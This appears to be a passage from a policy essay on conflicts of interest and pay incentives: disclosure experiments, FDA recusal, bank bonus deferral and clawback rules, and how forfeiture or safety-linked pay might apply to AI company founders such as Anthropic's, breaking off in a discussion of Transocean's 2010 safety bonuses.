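Disclosure is easier than recusal because the interested person tells everyone about his stake and still takes part, as Delaware law lets a director do. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure to some extent.

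Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers who could study a jar of coins closely estimated its value for people who had seen it only briefly from a distance. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to offset the increase.

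*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has given fair warning feels free to push harder. The other is strategic, since an adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice will exaggerate it to compensate.

Some experiments find that feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the perverse effects of disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge this but reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor with a conflict usually believes his own advice. That is a fair point, although Cain was defending his own earlier result. The jar experiments are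 also unrealistic, since a stranger guessing at coins cannot fire or sue the adviser. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave the advisers in a similar experiment a reputation to protect, and report that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

In a threshold decision, the chief executive is the adviser who discloses his interests, and he has no competing adviser inside the company. He probably also believes what he says, which is the case that worries Cain and Banker most. The directors can learn from Anthropic's prospectus exactly how many shares Dario Amodei owns, but not how far to discount his view that a model is safe. The list of holdings in a recusal procedure is therefore much more useful for deciding who should leave than for justifying letting everybody stay.

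### When the absent person's view is already known

Lurie's recount removed the conflicted members' votes but not what they had said in discussion. They may have persuaded some of the other members, so the recount could understate the effect of full recusal. Lurie and colleagues checked for this by testing whether committees with more conflicted members voted more favourably overall, and found no relationship. Ackerley and colleagues reviewed transcripts and saw no sign that experts with links to competitors had talked the others into unanimous votes.

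FDA experts are equals, though, and they don't work for the company whose drug they are judging. A chief executive is the boss of the staff who ran the tests, and the directors may have worked with him for years. Even if he leaves before the discussion starts, everyone knows the release date he has promised. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's second experiment, the agents' private estimates followed their clients' public ones closely (a correlation of 0.63), though the agents had met those clients only that day. In the third, agents who never met their clients showed less bias than the rest ($1.4 million against $3.5 million), but the difference was not statistically significant.

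The order of events may therefore matter as much as the chief executive's absence. In the procedure from the last section, he gives the committee his account and then leaves. It would be better if the members first read the staff's results and their own advisers' assessment, and each wrote down a provisional answer, before hearing from him. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman cite research showing that seeing a number pulls people's later estimates towards it without their noticing. The members would still know what the chief executive wants, but they would have committed themselves to a view before he argued for his.

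### From thousands of dollars to billions

The FDA automatically excluded experts who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company, so the studies measured only the bias that remained among experts with smaller stakes. Of the 49 investments that Ackerley and colleagues list in the makers of the drugs and devices under review, 29 were worth $25,000 or less, and none was known to exceed $100,000. Dario Amodei's holding of about $20 billion is about 200,000 times the FDA's dollar limit. Even Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, with less than $1 million each, would have exceeded that limit.

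It is harder to say whether bias keeps growing with the amount of money at stake. Dennis Thompson argued that a bigger stake makes a conflict worse, and it would be surprising if a billion dollars swayed people less than a consulting fee. But someone with $20 billion would live no differently on $19 billion, and FDA experts with little money at stake may have cared more about each dollar. The five-fold odds for members of a company's advisory board also suggest that closeness to a company can matter more than the amount it pays, although few experts can have been in that position.

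The small-stakes studies are better evidence that a chief executive will lean towards release than of how strongly he will do so. They also give little reason to expect that selling his shares would remove this bias.

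## Deferred pay, malus and clawback in banking since 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, banking regulators left bankers in charge of risky decisions in which they had a personal stake, but changed when and how banks could pay them.

Deferred pay, malus and clawback were meant to solve a problem of timing. A bank can record a profit on a loan this year and learn only five years later that the borrower cannot repay. Suppose a trade earns £10 million a year for four years and loses £100 million in the fifth. A banker who receives 10% of each year's profit collects £4 million over the first four years and nothing in the fifth. He ends up £4 million better off, although the trade has lost the bank £60 million, not counting his bonuses.

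### What the executives of two failed banks took home

The chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, each lost more than $900 million on paper from the peak share prices of early 2007. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have caused the crisis, since executives would not deliberately gamble away their own fortunes.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked that argument against the banks' filings. They added up, in 2009 dollars, what the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000, excluding salaries.

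| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
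| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money, but the executives kept all their bonuses, including the large ones for 2006, which both boards had justified by citing record earnings.

Both banks already made executives wait five years before they could sell the shares in their pay packages. The wait did little to make them care less about the current share price, because they had worked there so long that another award became free to sell every year, and they sold shares every year. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise early if the share price rose far enough, which usually happened within a year.

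Bebchuk and colleagues caution that although the executives had a reason to take excessive risks, this does not prove that they acted on it. The executives still held millions of shares when the banks fell, so they evidently did not see the collapse coming.

### Large stakes did not make banks safer

*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks whose chief executives held large stakes came through the crisis better. Banks whose chiefs had incentives closer to those of shareholders may even have done worse. Banks that paid their chiefs more in options, or a larger fraction in cash bonuses, did not do worse. These findings suggest that bonuses were not the whole problem. The chiefs did not sell down their holdings before the crisis, and they lost a great deal of money in it. Stulz (2012) listed the largest holdings, with James Cayne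 of Bear Stearns first at $1,062 million and Richard Fuld of Lehman second at $911.5 million.

The two studies agree on more than they seem to, since one counts the cash that executives took out over nine years and the other looks at what they held when the crisis began. They do disagree over whether pay drove the risks. Bhagat and Bolton's *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sides with Bebchuk and colleagues, partly because bank chiefs sold about 100 times as much of their own banks' stock as they bought on the open market. That ratio is less striking than it sounds, because executives receive shares as pay and rarely need to buy any.

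Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result weakens the argument that an owner with $20 billion in Anthropic will be careful because he has so much to lose. Cayne and Fuld each had around a billion dollars at stake, and it did not save their banks. Owning more shares would not have helped under either of two possible explanations. One is that they believed in their bets. The other is that shareholders in a heavily indebted bank gain from risks whose worst losses fall on lenders and taxpayers, so a chief executive who thinks like a shareholder will take those risks too.

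### How the British rules treat a £2 million bonus

G20 leaders promised common pay standards in 2009, and the EU and the UK each turned them into binding rules. The UK's rules are the easiest to follow from award to clawback. They are set by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and apply mainly to "material risk takers", the directors, senior managers and other staff who can expose a bank to serious risk. The smallest banks are exempt from most of the rules, as are risk takers who earn no more than £660,000 in total, if bonuses make up no more than 33% of it.

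Under the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration* chapter, a bank that awards a senior manager £2 million must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest:

0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £1,340,000 = £1,068,000

The manager can have the other £932,000 at once. The deferred part vests, meaning it becomes his, over at least four years and no faster than in equal yearly instalments, so at most £267,000 a year. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, including, where possible, debt that the bank can write down if it gets into trouble. Such debt gives the manager a reason to care whether the bank survives, but unlike shares, it does not offer unlimited gains if a gamble pays off.

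These figures date from October 2025. Until then, the highest-paid senior managers waited up to seven years for all their deferred pay, according to the PRA's announcement of the change, and none of it vested before the third year. The average wait for deferred pay has fallen from five years to two and a half. PRA head Sam Woods said the new rules would cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures that contributed to the 2008 crisis (FStech, *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*).

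The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement that made the change, cites an internal analysis as evidence for a four-year deferral period. In that analysis, 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, and fewer than half within three. The PRA also wanted British banks to compete for staff with banks in countries that have shorter deferral periods.

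The analysis probably makes the four-year limit look better than it is, since the data cannot include outcomes that nobody has discovered yet. The deferred bonus also vests in equal steps, so after three years, when fewer than half of the bad outcomes have surfaced, the manager already owns three-quarters of it. The bank can cancel only the last quarter and would have to claw back the rest.

The PRA also let banks apply the shorter schedule to bonuses awarded under the old rules but not yet paid. Bankers who had made decisions expecting to wait seven years could therefore be paid sooner. Even after a decision has been made, regulators can weaken an incentive that depends on their rules.

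### When a bank cuts a bonus, and who decides

Malus applies to deferred pay that has not vested. At a minimum, a bank should use it if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, if the bank or the banker's unit suffers a material downturn, or if risk management fails badly. The PRA's guidance to banks, *Remuneration* (2025), adds that a failure of risk management counts even if the bank loses no money, so a bank can cut bonuses after a near miss.

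Clawback lets a bank recover bonuses it has already paid, for at least seven years from the award. The bank can extend this to ten years for senior managers if an investigation is under way. The grounds are narrower than for malus, because a downturn alone is not enough. *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014), by the law firm Doyle Clayton, explains that the PRA had proposed wider grounds but dropped some of them before the rule took effect in 2015.

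The bank itself decides whether to cut or reclaim a banker's pay. At a large bank, a remuneration committee of non-executive directors prepares the decision with information from the risk, compliance and audit departments, and the banker can respond. The PRA tells banks to consider managers who should have known and the senior people who set the culture, as well as the culprit. During an investigation, the bank should freeze any pay the banker has not yet received. In choosing the amount, the committee weighs fines, losses, harm to customers and damage to the bank's reputation.

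Two further rules stop bankers from avoiding malus and clawback. First, staff must promise not to hedge or insure against a cut, because a banker who bets against his own bank's shares can win back what he loses on the bonus. The second rule applies when a banker changes jobs and the new employer replaces the deferred pay he loses by leaving, as often happens. Without it, this "buy-out" would let him escape any cut his old bank would have made. Under the PRA Rulebook, the old bank can tell the new one how much it would have cut, and the new bank must then reduce the buy-out or try to recover the money.

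### The EU and the United States

The EU's rules closely resemble the UK's but still cap bonuses. According to a summary by the consultancy Mercer, a bonus may not exceed 100% of salary, or 200% if shareholders approve. The UK abolished the same cap in October 2023.

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a large bonus deferred | At least 40% up to £660,000, 60% above | At least 40%, or 60% for very high amounts | No general rule |
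| Shortest deferral | 4 years | 4 years, or 5 for top managers of significant banks | No general rule |
| Paid in shares or similar instruments | At least 50% | At least 50% | No general rule |
| Clawback | 7 years, up to 10 for senior managers | Period not fixed in the directive | 3 financial years before an accounting restatement |
| Bonus cap | None since 2023 | 100% of salary, or 200% with shareholders' approval | None |

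The United States planned similar rules. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, gave six agencies nine months to ban pay that encourages inappropriate risks at large financial firms. They published a proposal in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016, under which senior executives at the largest firms would have deferred 60% of their annual incentive pay for four years and faced clawback for seven. Some of the agencies, without the Federal Reserve, proposed the 2016 text again in 2024. None of these proposals became a final rule.

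The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 10D-1 in 2022. Under the rule, stock exchanges have since late 2023 required every listed company, not only banks, to have a clawback policy. If a company has to correct its published accounts because of a material error, it must, with very few exceptions, recover any pay for the previous three financial years that exceeds what its executives would have earned on the correct figures.

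The American rule is stricter than the British one in one respect. As the National Law Review pointed out when the rule was still a proposal, even an executive who had nothing to do with the error must repay, whereas a British bank can consider how close the banker was to the failure. But the American rule does not apply when a bank takes disastrous risks and reports them accurately. It also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it excludes discretionary bonuses and shares that a founder has owned from the start.

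### Why waiting can backfire

Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp worked out the economics of deferral in *Only Time Will Tell* (2021) and applied it to banking regulation in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022). The longer a bank waits to pay a bonus, the more it learns about whether the banker was careful. But the banker values the promised bonus less with each year of delay. A bank that wants careful staff at the lowest cost will therefore defer the bonus until another year's information is no longer worth the extra pay needed to make up for the delay.

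A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A banker can lend carefully, which costs him £100,000 in effort, or carelessly. Careful loans never go wrong, and careless ones go wrong 40% of the time. The bank promises a bonus *B* after *t* years and cancels it if a loan has gone bad by then. He values money a year away at 90% of money today. If *s* is the share of bad loans that have come to light by the payday, he lends carefully when

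*B* × 0.9^*t* × 0.4 × *s* ≥ £100,000.

The left side is what he expects to lose by being careless. The shares below for three and four years fit the PRA's finding, and the others are guesses.

| Payday | Bad loans discovered by then | Smallest bonus that makes him careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | £2,778,000 |
| 3 years | 45% | £762,000 |
| 4 years | 70% | £544,000 |
| 7 years | 90% | £581,000 |

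After one year the bank has learned almost nothing about the loans, so it would need an enormous bonus to encourage careful lending. Of these paydays, year four costs the bank least. Suppose careful lending is worth £560,000 to the shareholders, because some of the losses from risky loans would fall on other people. They would pay the £544,000 it costs with a four-year wait. If a regulator insists on seven years, the cost rises to £581,000, so they stop paying for careful lending and the loans get riskier.

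The rule can also make lending safer. Suppose another bank offers the same banker £1 million. If his own bank accepts careless lending, it matches the offer in cash. To lend carefully, he wants another £100,000 for the effort. The deferred £544,000 is worth only £357,000 to him today, so the bank adds £743,000 in cash. Careful lending therefore costs it £287,000 more.

If a rule then requires the bank to defer 40% of all pay for four years, the cost of the careless package rises to about £1,160,000, because the banker wants compensation for the wait. The careful package already defers 42%, so its cost doesn't change. It now costs only about £128,000 more than the careless one, and shareholders who value care at £200,000 will pay the difference.

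Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp reach the same result in a more general model. A moderate compulsory delay reliably makes bankers more careful only if they have good enough job offers elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information arrives. A very long delay always makes them less careful. As in the example, the regulator sets the payment date, but shareholders still decide how much care to pay for.

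The model also assumes that the banker knows when he is being careless. If Cayne and Fuld sincerely thought their banks were safe, deferring their pay would have given them little reason to act differently.

### Measured effects

The best evidence on deferral comes from Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna, who studied the UK's pay code for banks in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021). After the code took effect, British banks took less risk than comparable firms and added less risk to the financial system. Their chief executives also resigned voluntarily more often. Regulators were tightening capital rules and supervision in the same years, so it is hard to attribute all of the improvement to the pay code.

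The bonus cap did worse. *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, by Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner, found that EU banks raised fixed pay to make up for the cap, with no fall in risk-taking. Executive turnover rose, mostly because chief executives left poorly performing banks. The cap also undermined the other rules, because a bank cannot apply malus to a salary. The PRA hopes that its shorter deferral periods will persuade banks to move pay from salaries back into bonuses, where it can be cut.

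A report by the institute for financial services (2016) for the European Commission was more positive, describing deferral, malus and the cap as effective incentives. It found no confirmation that banks were losing staff to unregulated industries. But the EU's rules had been in force for only about two years, too short for many of the risks to surface. The report also found problems with clawback clauses.

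### Taking the money back

Publicly known cases of banks recovering money they had already paid out are fairly rare. Malus is much easier, because the bank still has the money. Clawback requires the bank to pursue a former colleague, possibly in court, for money they have paid tax on and perhaps spent.

The biggest case is Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure in December 2013. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million, and senators questioned its chief executive, John Stumpf. A week later the board cancelled $41 million of his unvested shares. In April 2017 it took back $28 million that the bank had already paid him. The board recovered or cancelled more than $180 million in all, including $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who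 had run the branches.

Stumpf lost a lot of money, so malus and clawback can work against a chief executive. But the board did not act until the scandal was national news, almost three years after the first press report. An executive who expects this will worry about publicity at least as much as about the conduct itself.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and return on equity, with no measure of risk. The chief executive, Greg Becker, sold $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks before the failure, and staff received their annual bonuses hours before regulators took over. After the failure, malus had little left to cancel, because unvested shares in a failed bank are worthless. The Senate Banking Committee voted 21–2 for a bill to let regulators recover pay from the executives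 of failed banks, but the full Senate did not vote on it in that Congress. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sued 17 former officers and directors for negligence, a much slower way to recover money than clawback.

Credit Suisse failed in the same month, although it had deferral, malus and clawback. After losing $5.5 billion in 2021 on a single client, the investment firm Archegos, it cut or recovered about $70 million of pay, roughly 1% of the loss. In 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS and wiped out about 16 billion francs of its write-down debt, and some employees lost deferred pay that the bank had linked to that debt. A Swiss court later ruled that the write-off was unlawful. The bank failed even though those employees stood to lose pay if it did, as the rules on write-down debt intend.

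## Applying deferral and clawback to the shares of AI founders and executives

A bank can cancel a deferred bonus because it still has the money. Dario Amodei already owns nearly all of his Anthropic shares, so Anthropic could withhold very little.

### What the chief executives hold

Anthropic paid Amodei $17.96 million in 2025, according to Financial Express. This included a salary of $654,167, $9.26 million in restricted stock units (which turn into shares as they vest) and $4.03 million in options to buy shares at a fixed price. Most of the rest was personal security and the proceeds of a share buyback. His stake of about $20 billion is worth over 1,100 times that total.

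The awards have grown since, because the share price has. Between June 2025 and July 2026 Amodei received about 4.6 million stock units, and in February 2026 he received 1.4 million options at $17.66. At the offer price of $83:

4,628,440 × $83 + 1,431,490 × ($83 − $17.66) ≈ $478 million.

Even if none of this had vested and Anthropic cancelled all of it, he would lose about 2% of his stake.

Malus would work better on hired executives. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 when he joined in 2024. About 8.2 million had not vested at the end of 2025, and they would be worth about $667 million at the offer price. Like a banker's employer, the company still holds a large part of his fortune.

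Anthropic's clawback policy lets it recover pay after a financial restatement. Deaths caused by one of its models would not trigger the policy unless the company also had to restate its accounts. Executives may not hedge their shares or pledge them as security for a loan. If the board dismisses Dario Amodei, the chief executive, without cause, he gets two years' salary and an extra year of vesting. Unless his contract counts a safety failure as cause, a board that removed him over one would have to let some of his shares vest early.

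Sam Altman, by contrast, has said he owns no equity in OpenAI. The company has described his only interest as a small indirect one through a fund of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and press reports said he received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Malus would therefore have almost nothing to cancel. If OpenAI ever grants him shares, it can attach conditions from the start.

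Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. His largest known pay award is from his car company, Tesla, whose shareholders approved up to about 424 million shares in November 2025. He earns them in twelve steps as Tesla's market value rises from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion and it meets profit and product targets. He must stay at least seven and a half years to receive any of them. That is a longer wait than British banks impose, but the targets reward growth, and none concerns the safety of AI models.

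### When founders and staff can sell

After a listing, insiders usually agree not to sell their shares for a set period, called a lock-up, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, Anthropic's founders must wait until the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or until 18 November 2027, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% of their shares about six months earlier. At the offer price, 29% of the 202.8 million shares and stock units that Amodei holds directly would be worth about $4.9 billion.

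The founders could also sell in the offering. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* reports from his regulatory filing that Amodei sold 3,378,378 shares to the underwriters for $280 million. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the seven founders' sales at $1.96 billion. Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his holding, so Tangermann's headline overstates the selling.

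Employees other than the founders could sell much sooner, up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Together with former employees, consultants, and directors and officers who are not founders, they could sell up to 316 million shares, worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* adds that they can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading, and the wait also makes it harder for someone who learns of an alarming test result to sell before the public hears of it.

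A holding period meant for safety would have to last much longer than a year. In the British regulator's analysis of banks, fewer than half of bad outcomes came to light within three years. A five-year rule would stop a founder from selling at a high price before a hidden problem surfaced. But it would not reduce his conflict of interest, because a safety delay could still cost him money. It would also expose him to a lot of price movement unrelated to safety. On 25 November, for example, the shares fell about 8% on a day when inflation and tariff news hit technology stocks generally.

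### Escrow, debt and capped gains

Founders can put shares they already own at risk by placing them in escrow. An independent agent holds the shares for some years and then returns them, unless a defined event has happened. Buyers of private companies often leave part of the price in escrow in case the seller's promises turn out to be false. Venture investors sometimes require founders to put their own shares back on a vesting schedule. The sellers and founders accept these terms because they want the buyer's or investor's money.

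Anthropic's founders would have to agree too. Under Delaware law, a new restriction on transferring shares binds those already issued only if the holder accepts it or votes for it. The founders also control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first did not include this voting power but a later one did. It advises founders to settle such terms before selling the first public share. Investors who want conditions on a founder's shares have the same deadline. They have missed it at Anthropic but still have time at OpenAI, which has delayed its listing.

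Anthropic already has one forfeiture rule. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contracts published with the prospectus, employees lose one class of shares if they go to work for a rival. These shares carry votes on a few matters but no money, and the founders do not receive them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The rule is easy to apply because where someone works is hard to dispute.

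A founder could also exchange shares for a debt-like claim, such as a fixed sum that the company pays in ten years unless a defined disaster happens first. Anthropic already pays Broadcom for the use of chips in similar long-term notes, whose 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A founder who held only such a claim would lose all of it in the disaster but nothing from a modest fall in the share price. But he would have to give up all further gains, and Anthropic would owe him $20 billion. The idea is more realistic for new awards to executives like Rao.

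Capping gains is another way to weaken the incentive to release models. From 2019, OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring. Altman had argued that they made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but not when many were competing.

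Suppose that a founder's shares are worth $20 billion and a cap limits him to $1 billion. If delaying a release would lower the share price by 5%, the delay would cost him nothing. Without the cap, he would gain financially by releasing if the chance of ruin were below 5%, but with it any chance of ruin is a financial reason to wait. However, he would still have his billion after a 90% fall in the price, so he has no financial reason to fear a disaster of that size or smaller. The cap still seems better than the present arrangement, but founders and investors would have to accept it while the company still needed their money, and OpenAI dropped its caps after it became successful.

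### The founders' pledge to give away 80%

The 80% that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to charity was worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. They may well keep the promise. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* says at least one founder plans to donate within weeks, but it also quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

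*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders can give to private foundations or donor-advised funds as well as ordinary charities. A donor-advised fund has no annual payout requirement, so donated shares could stay there for years while the founder advises on where the money should go.

Giving shares away doesn't necessarily reduce a founder's control of the company either. Each founder has a vote on how to use the 50.1% as long as they keep at least 2% of the shares they held at the listing. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities.

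A founder who gives his shares to a fund and advises it on grants will not get richer when the share price rises, but he may still care a great deal about the price, because a donor can always find a good use for more money. KSL recounts that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, as doctoral students, discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. If a delay took 5% off the share price, Amodei would have about $800 million less to give. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, which is in line with the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for its best charities, that is about 160,000 lives. A donor who thinks this way might find a delay harder to accept than an owner who meant to keep the money, though he would presumably also count the lives that a dangerous model puts at risk.

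Anthropic's charitable fund creates a similar incentive for its directors. The company gave the fund 846.8 million shares, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50%. Canelakes calculates that the next such rise would come at about $124.50 a share.

A founder would lose his interest in the donated shares only if he gave them away irrevocably to a body he neither runs nor advises, and that body sold them on a fixed timetable. He would still have the 20% he plans to keep.

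### A sample forfeiture clause

At the listing ceremony Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models are safe. He could put money behind that promise by signing a clause like this:

> The founder places 40 million shares with an independent escrow agent. He may vote them but may not sell, pledge or hedge them. He forfeits all of them if a model that the company trained while he made its safety decisions kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage in one incident, or substantially helps someone to do so. He forfeits a tenth if such a model breaks into outside computer systems without permission, or if the company breaches its safety framework. An arbitration body appoints a panel of three, none with a financial interest in an AI company, to rule on each event. If the founder reports the event to the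 panel within three days of learning of it, he forfeits only a quarter of the amount due. If he hides it, he forfeits everything. The escrow ends seven years after he last makes a safety decision, whether or not he still works for the company. Forfeited shares go to a fund for victims and do not count towards any charitable pledge.

The 40 million shares are worth $3.3 billion, slightly less than the stake Amodei plans to keep. The last rule matters because without it he could offer shares he had already promised to charity and lose nothing he had planned to spend.

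The limits that define the event, 50 people and $1 billion, come from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face would not have met them, so the clause also has a smaller penalty for unauthorised access. Under that penalty, a founder in charge at the time would have lost four million shares, or one million if he had reported the break-in promptly.

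The penalty for breaching the safety framework is easier to avoid, because the founder can help loosen the framework. To counter this, the panel could apply the current version or the one in force when he signed, whichever is stricter. Causation is the hardest question. If an attacker used models from three companies, the panel would have to decide whether any one model helped substantially, and the founder's lawyers could argue about that for years.

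An outside panel, rather than the board's safety and risk committee, should rule on a founder's shares. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei is to sit on the committee that handles board nominations. A director should not have to rule on $3 billion of a founder's money when the founder's sister may have a say in that director's next term. An outside panel avoids this conflict, though it still depends on the company for its evidence.

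The seven-year wait after a founder leaves is as long as the shortest clawback period for British bankers. A founder who runs the company for another 15 years would wait 22 years for his shares, and he might come to think of them as already lost, which would weaken the incentive. The clause still applies after he leaves, so he cannot escape it by resigning. But his successor might release a model that the founder had trained and rightly held back, so the panel would need the power to excuse him from forfeiture.

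**Hiding an incident.** Suppose a delay would certainly cut the share price by 5%, while a release might lead to an event that cuts it by 10% and triggers the full forfeiture.

| Terms | Founder's loss if the event happens | On money alone, he releases if its chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | $2.0 billion | 50% |
| Forfeits all 40 million shares | $5.0 billion | 20% |
| Forfeits a quarter, because he reports it | $2.8 billion | 37% |

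The clause makes him much more careful, although a 20% chance of killing more than 50 people is still far too high. The discount for reporting undoes more than half of that improvement. But without it he would have no financial reason to report anything, since he would lose the same shares whether he confessed or the panel found out. With the discount, he is better off reporting if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%.

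The clause could raise that chance by paying employees who report an incident. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Here even 1% of the forfeited shares would be worth $33 million.

A founder with $20 billion might care more about his say in the company than about 40 million shares. Under the present rules he could lose all those shares and still help to direct the 50.1% vote. The clause could also take away his role in directing that vote, much as Anthropic's employees lose their special voting shares when they join a rival. Losing that role would probably deter him more than losing the money, but it would also give him a stronger reason to hide what had happened.

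## Pay tied to safety outcomes

A forfeiture clause costs a founder nothing until an incident happens. A company can also tie its executives' annual bonuses to safety. Oil drillers and aircraft makers have done this for years, and Microsoft started in 2024.

To tie a bonus to safety, a board picks a metric, such as injuries per hour worked, and a weight, which is the share of the bonus that depends on that metric. It then sets a target that earns the full amount and a payout curve, which determines how much a better or worse result earns. Most boards also keep the power to change the payout afterwards. The choice of metric matters most. The drilling company Transocean had the safest year in its history in 2010 by its own measures, even though its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April that year, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees.

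### Transocean's bonus for 2010

Transocean (2011) sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission the full calculation of its executives' bonuses in response to the agency's question. Safety made up 25% of the bonus, split equally between two metrics.

The first metric was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. The target was 0.73, and the company recorded 0.74. A result 10% worse than the target earned 75% of the target payout and one 10% better earned 150%, so the company's result earned about 95%. The second metric scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The company beat this target and earned 134.8%. Together, the two metrics gave the executives 115% of their target safety bonus in the year of the explosion.

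The injury rate counts a death as one injury, the same as a cut that needs stitches. The severity scale stopped at 30, even for an incident that could kill everyone on board. Rig managers scored incidents on their own rigs, subject to review by the company. Neither metric covered the condition of a well or of the equipment meant to prevent a blowout.

The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended cutting the injury-rate part to zero, and the board's pay committee agreed. It left the severity part alone.

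| Measure | Weight | Share of full bonus earned by formula | After the committee's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 25% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| New planning software | 15% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Total | 100% | 56.7% | 44.8% |

Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) reports a bonus of $374,062 for Newman and total pay of $5.8 million. The committee's cut over the explosion therefore cost him about $99,000, which was less than 2% of his total pay and less than he earned for the new planning software.

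The committee had been stricter before. It cancelled the safety part of the bonus in 2008 because of deaths, and the whole bonus in 2009 after deaths in four regions within a short time. An executive could hardly have predicted from these decisions how 11 deaths would affect his bonus. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after the press noticed the bonuses, the senior executives announced they would give the safety part to a fund for the victims' families.

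### Why measuring one task can hurt another

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence that its refineries were safe. Falls and cuts happen often enough to track from year to year, but preventing them does little to prevent refinery explosions, which are too rare to track that way.

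The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that tying pay to only the measurable parts of a job can do more harm than offering no performance pay.

1. An employee has two tasks and limited time. The employer can measure the first task but not the second.
2. On a fixed salary, the employee does some of both, because most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.
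3. A bonus for the first task makes an hour spent on it worth more to the employee. An hour on the second still earns nothing extra.
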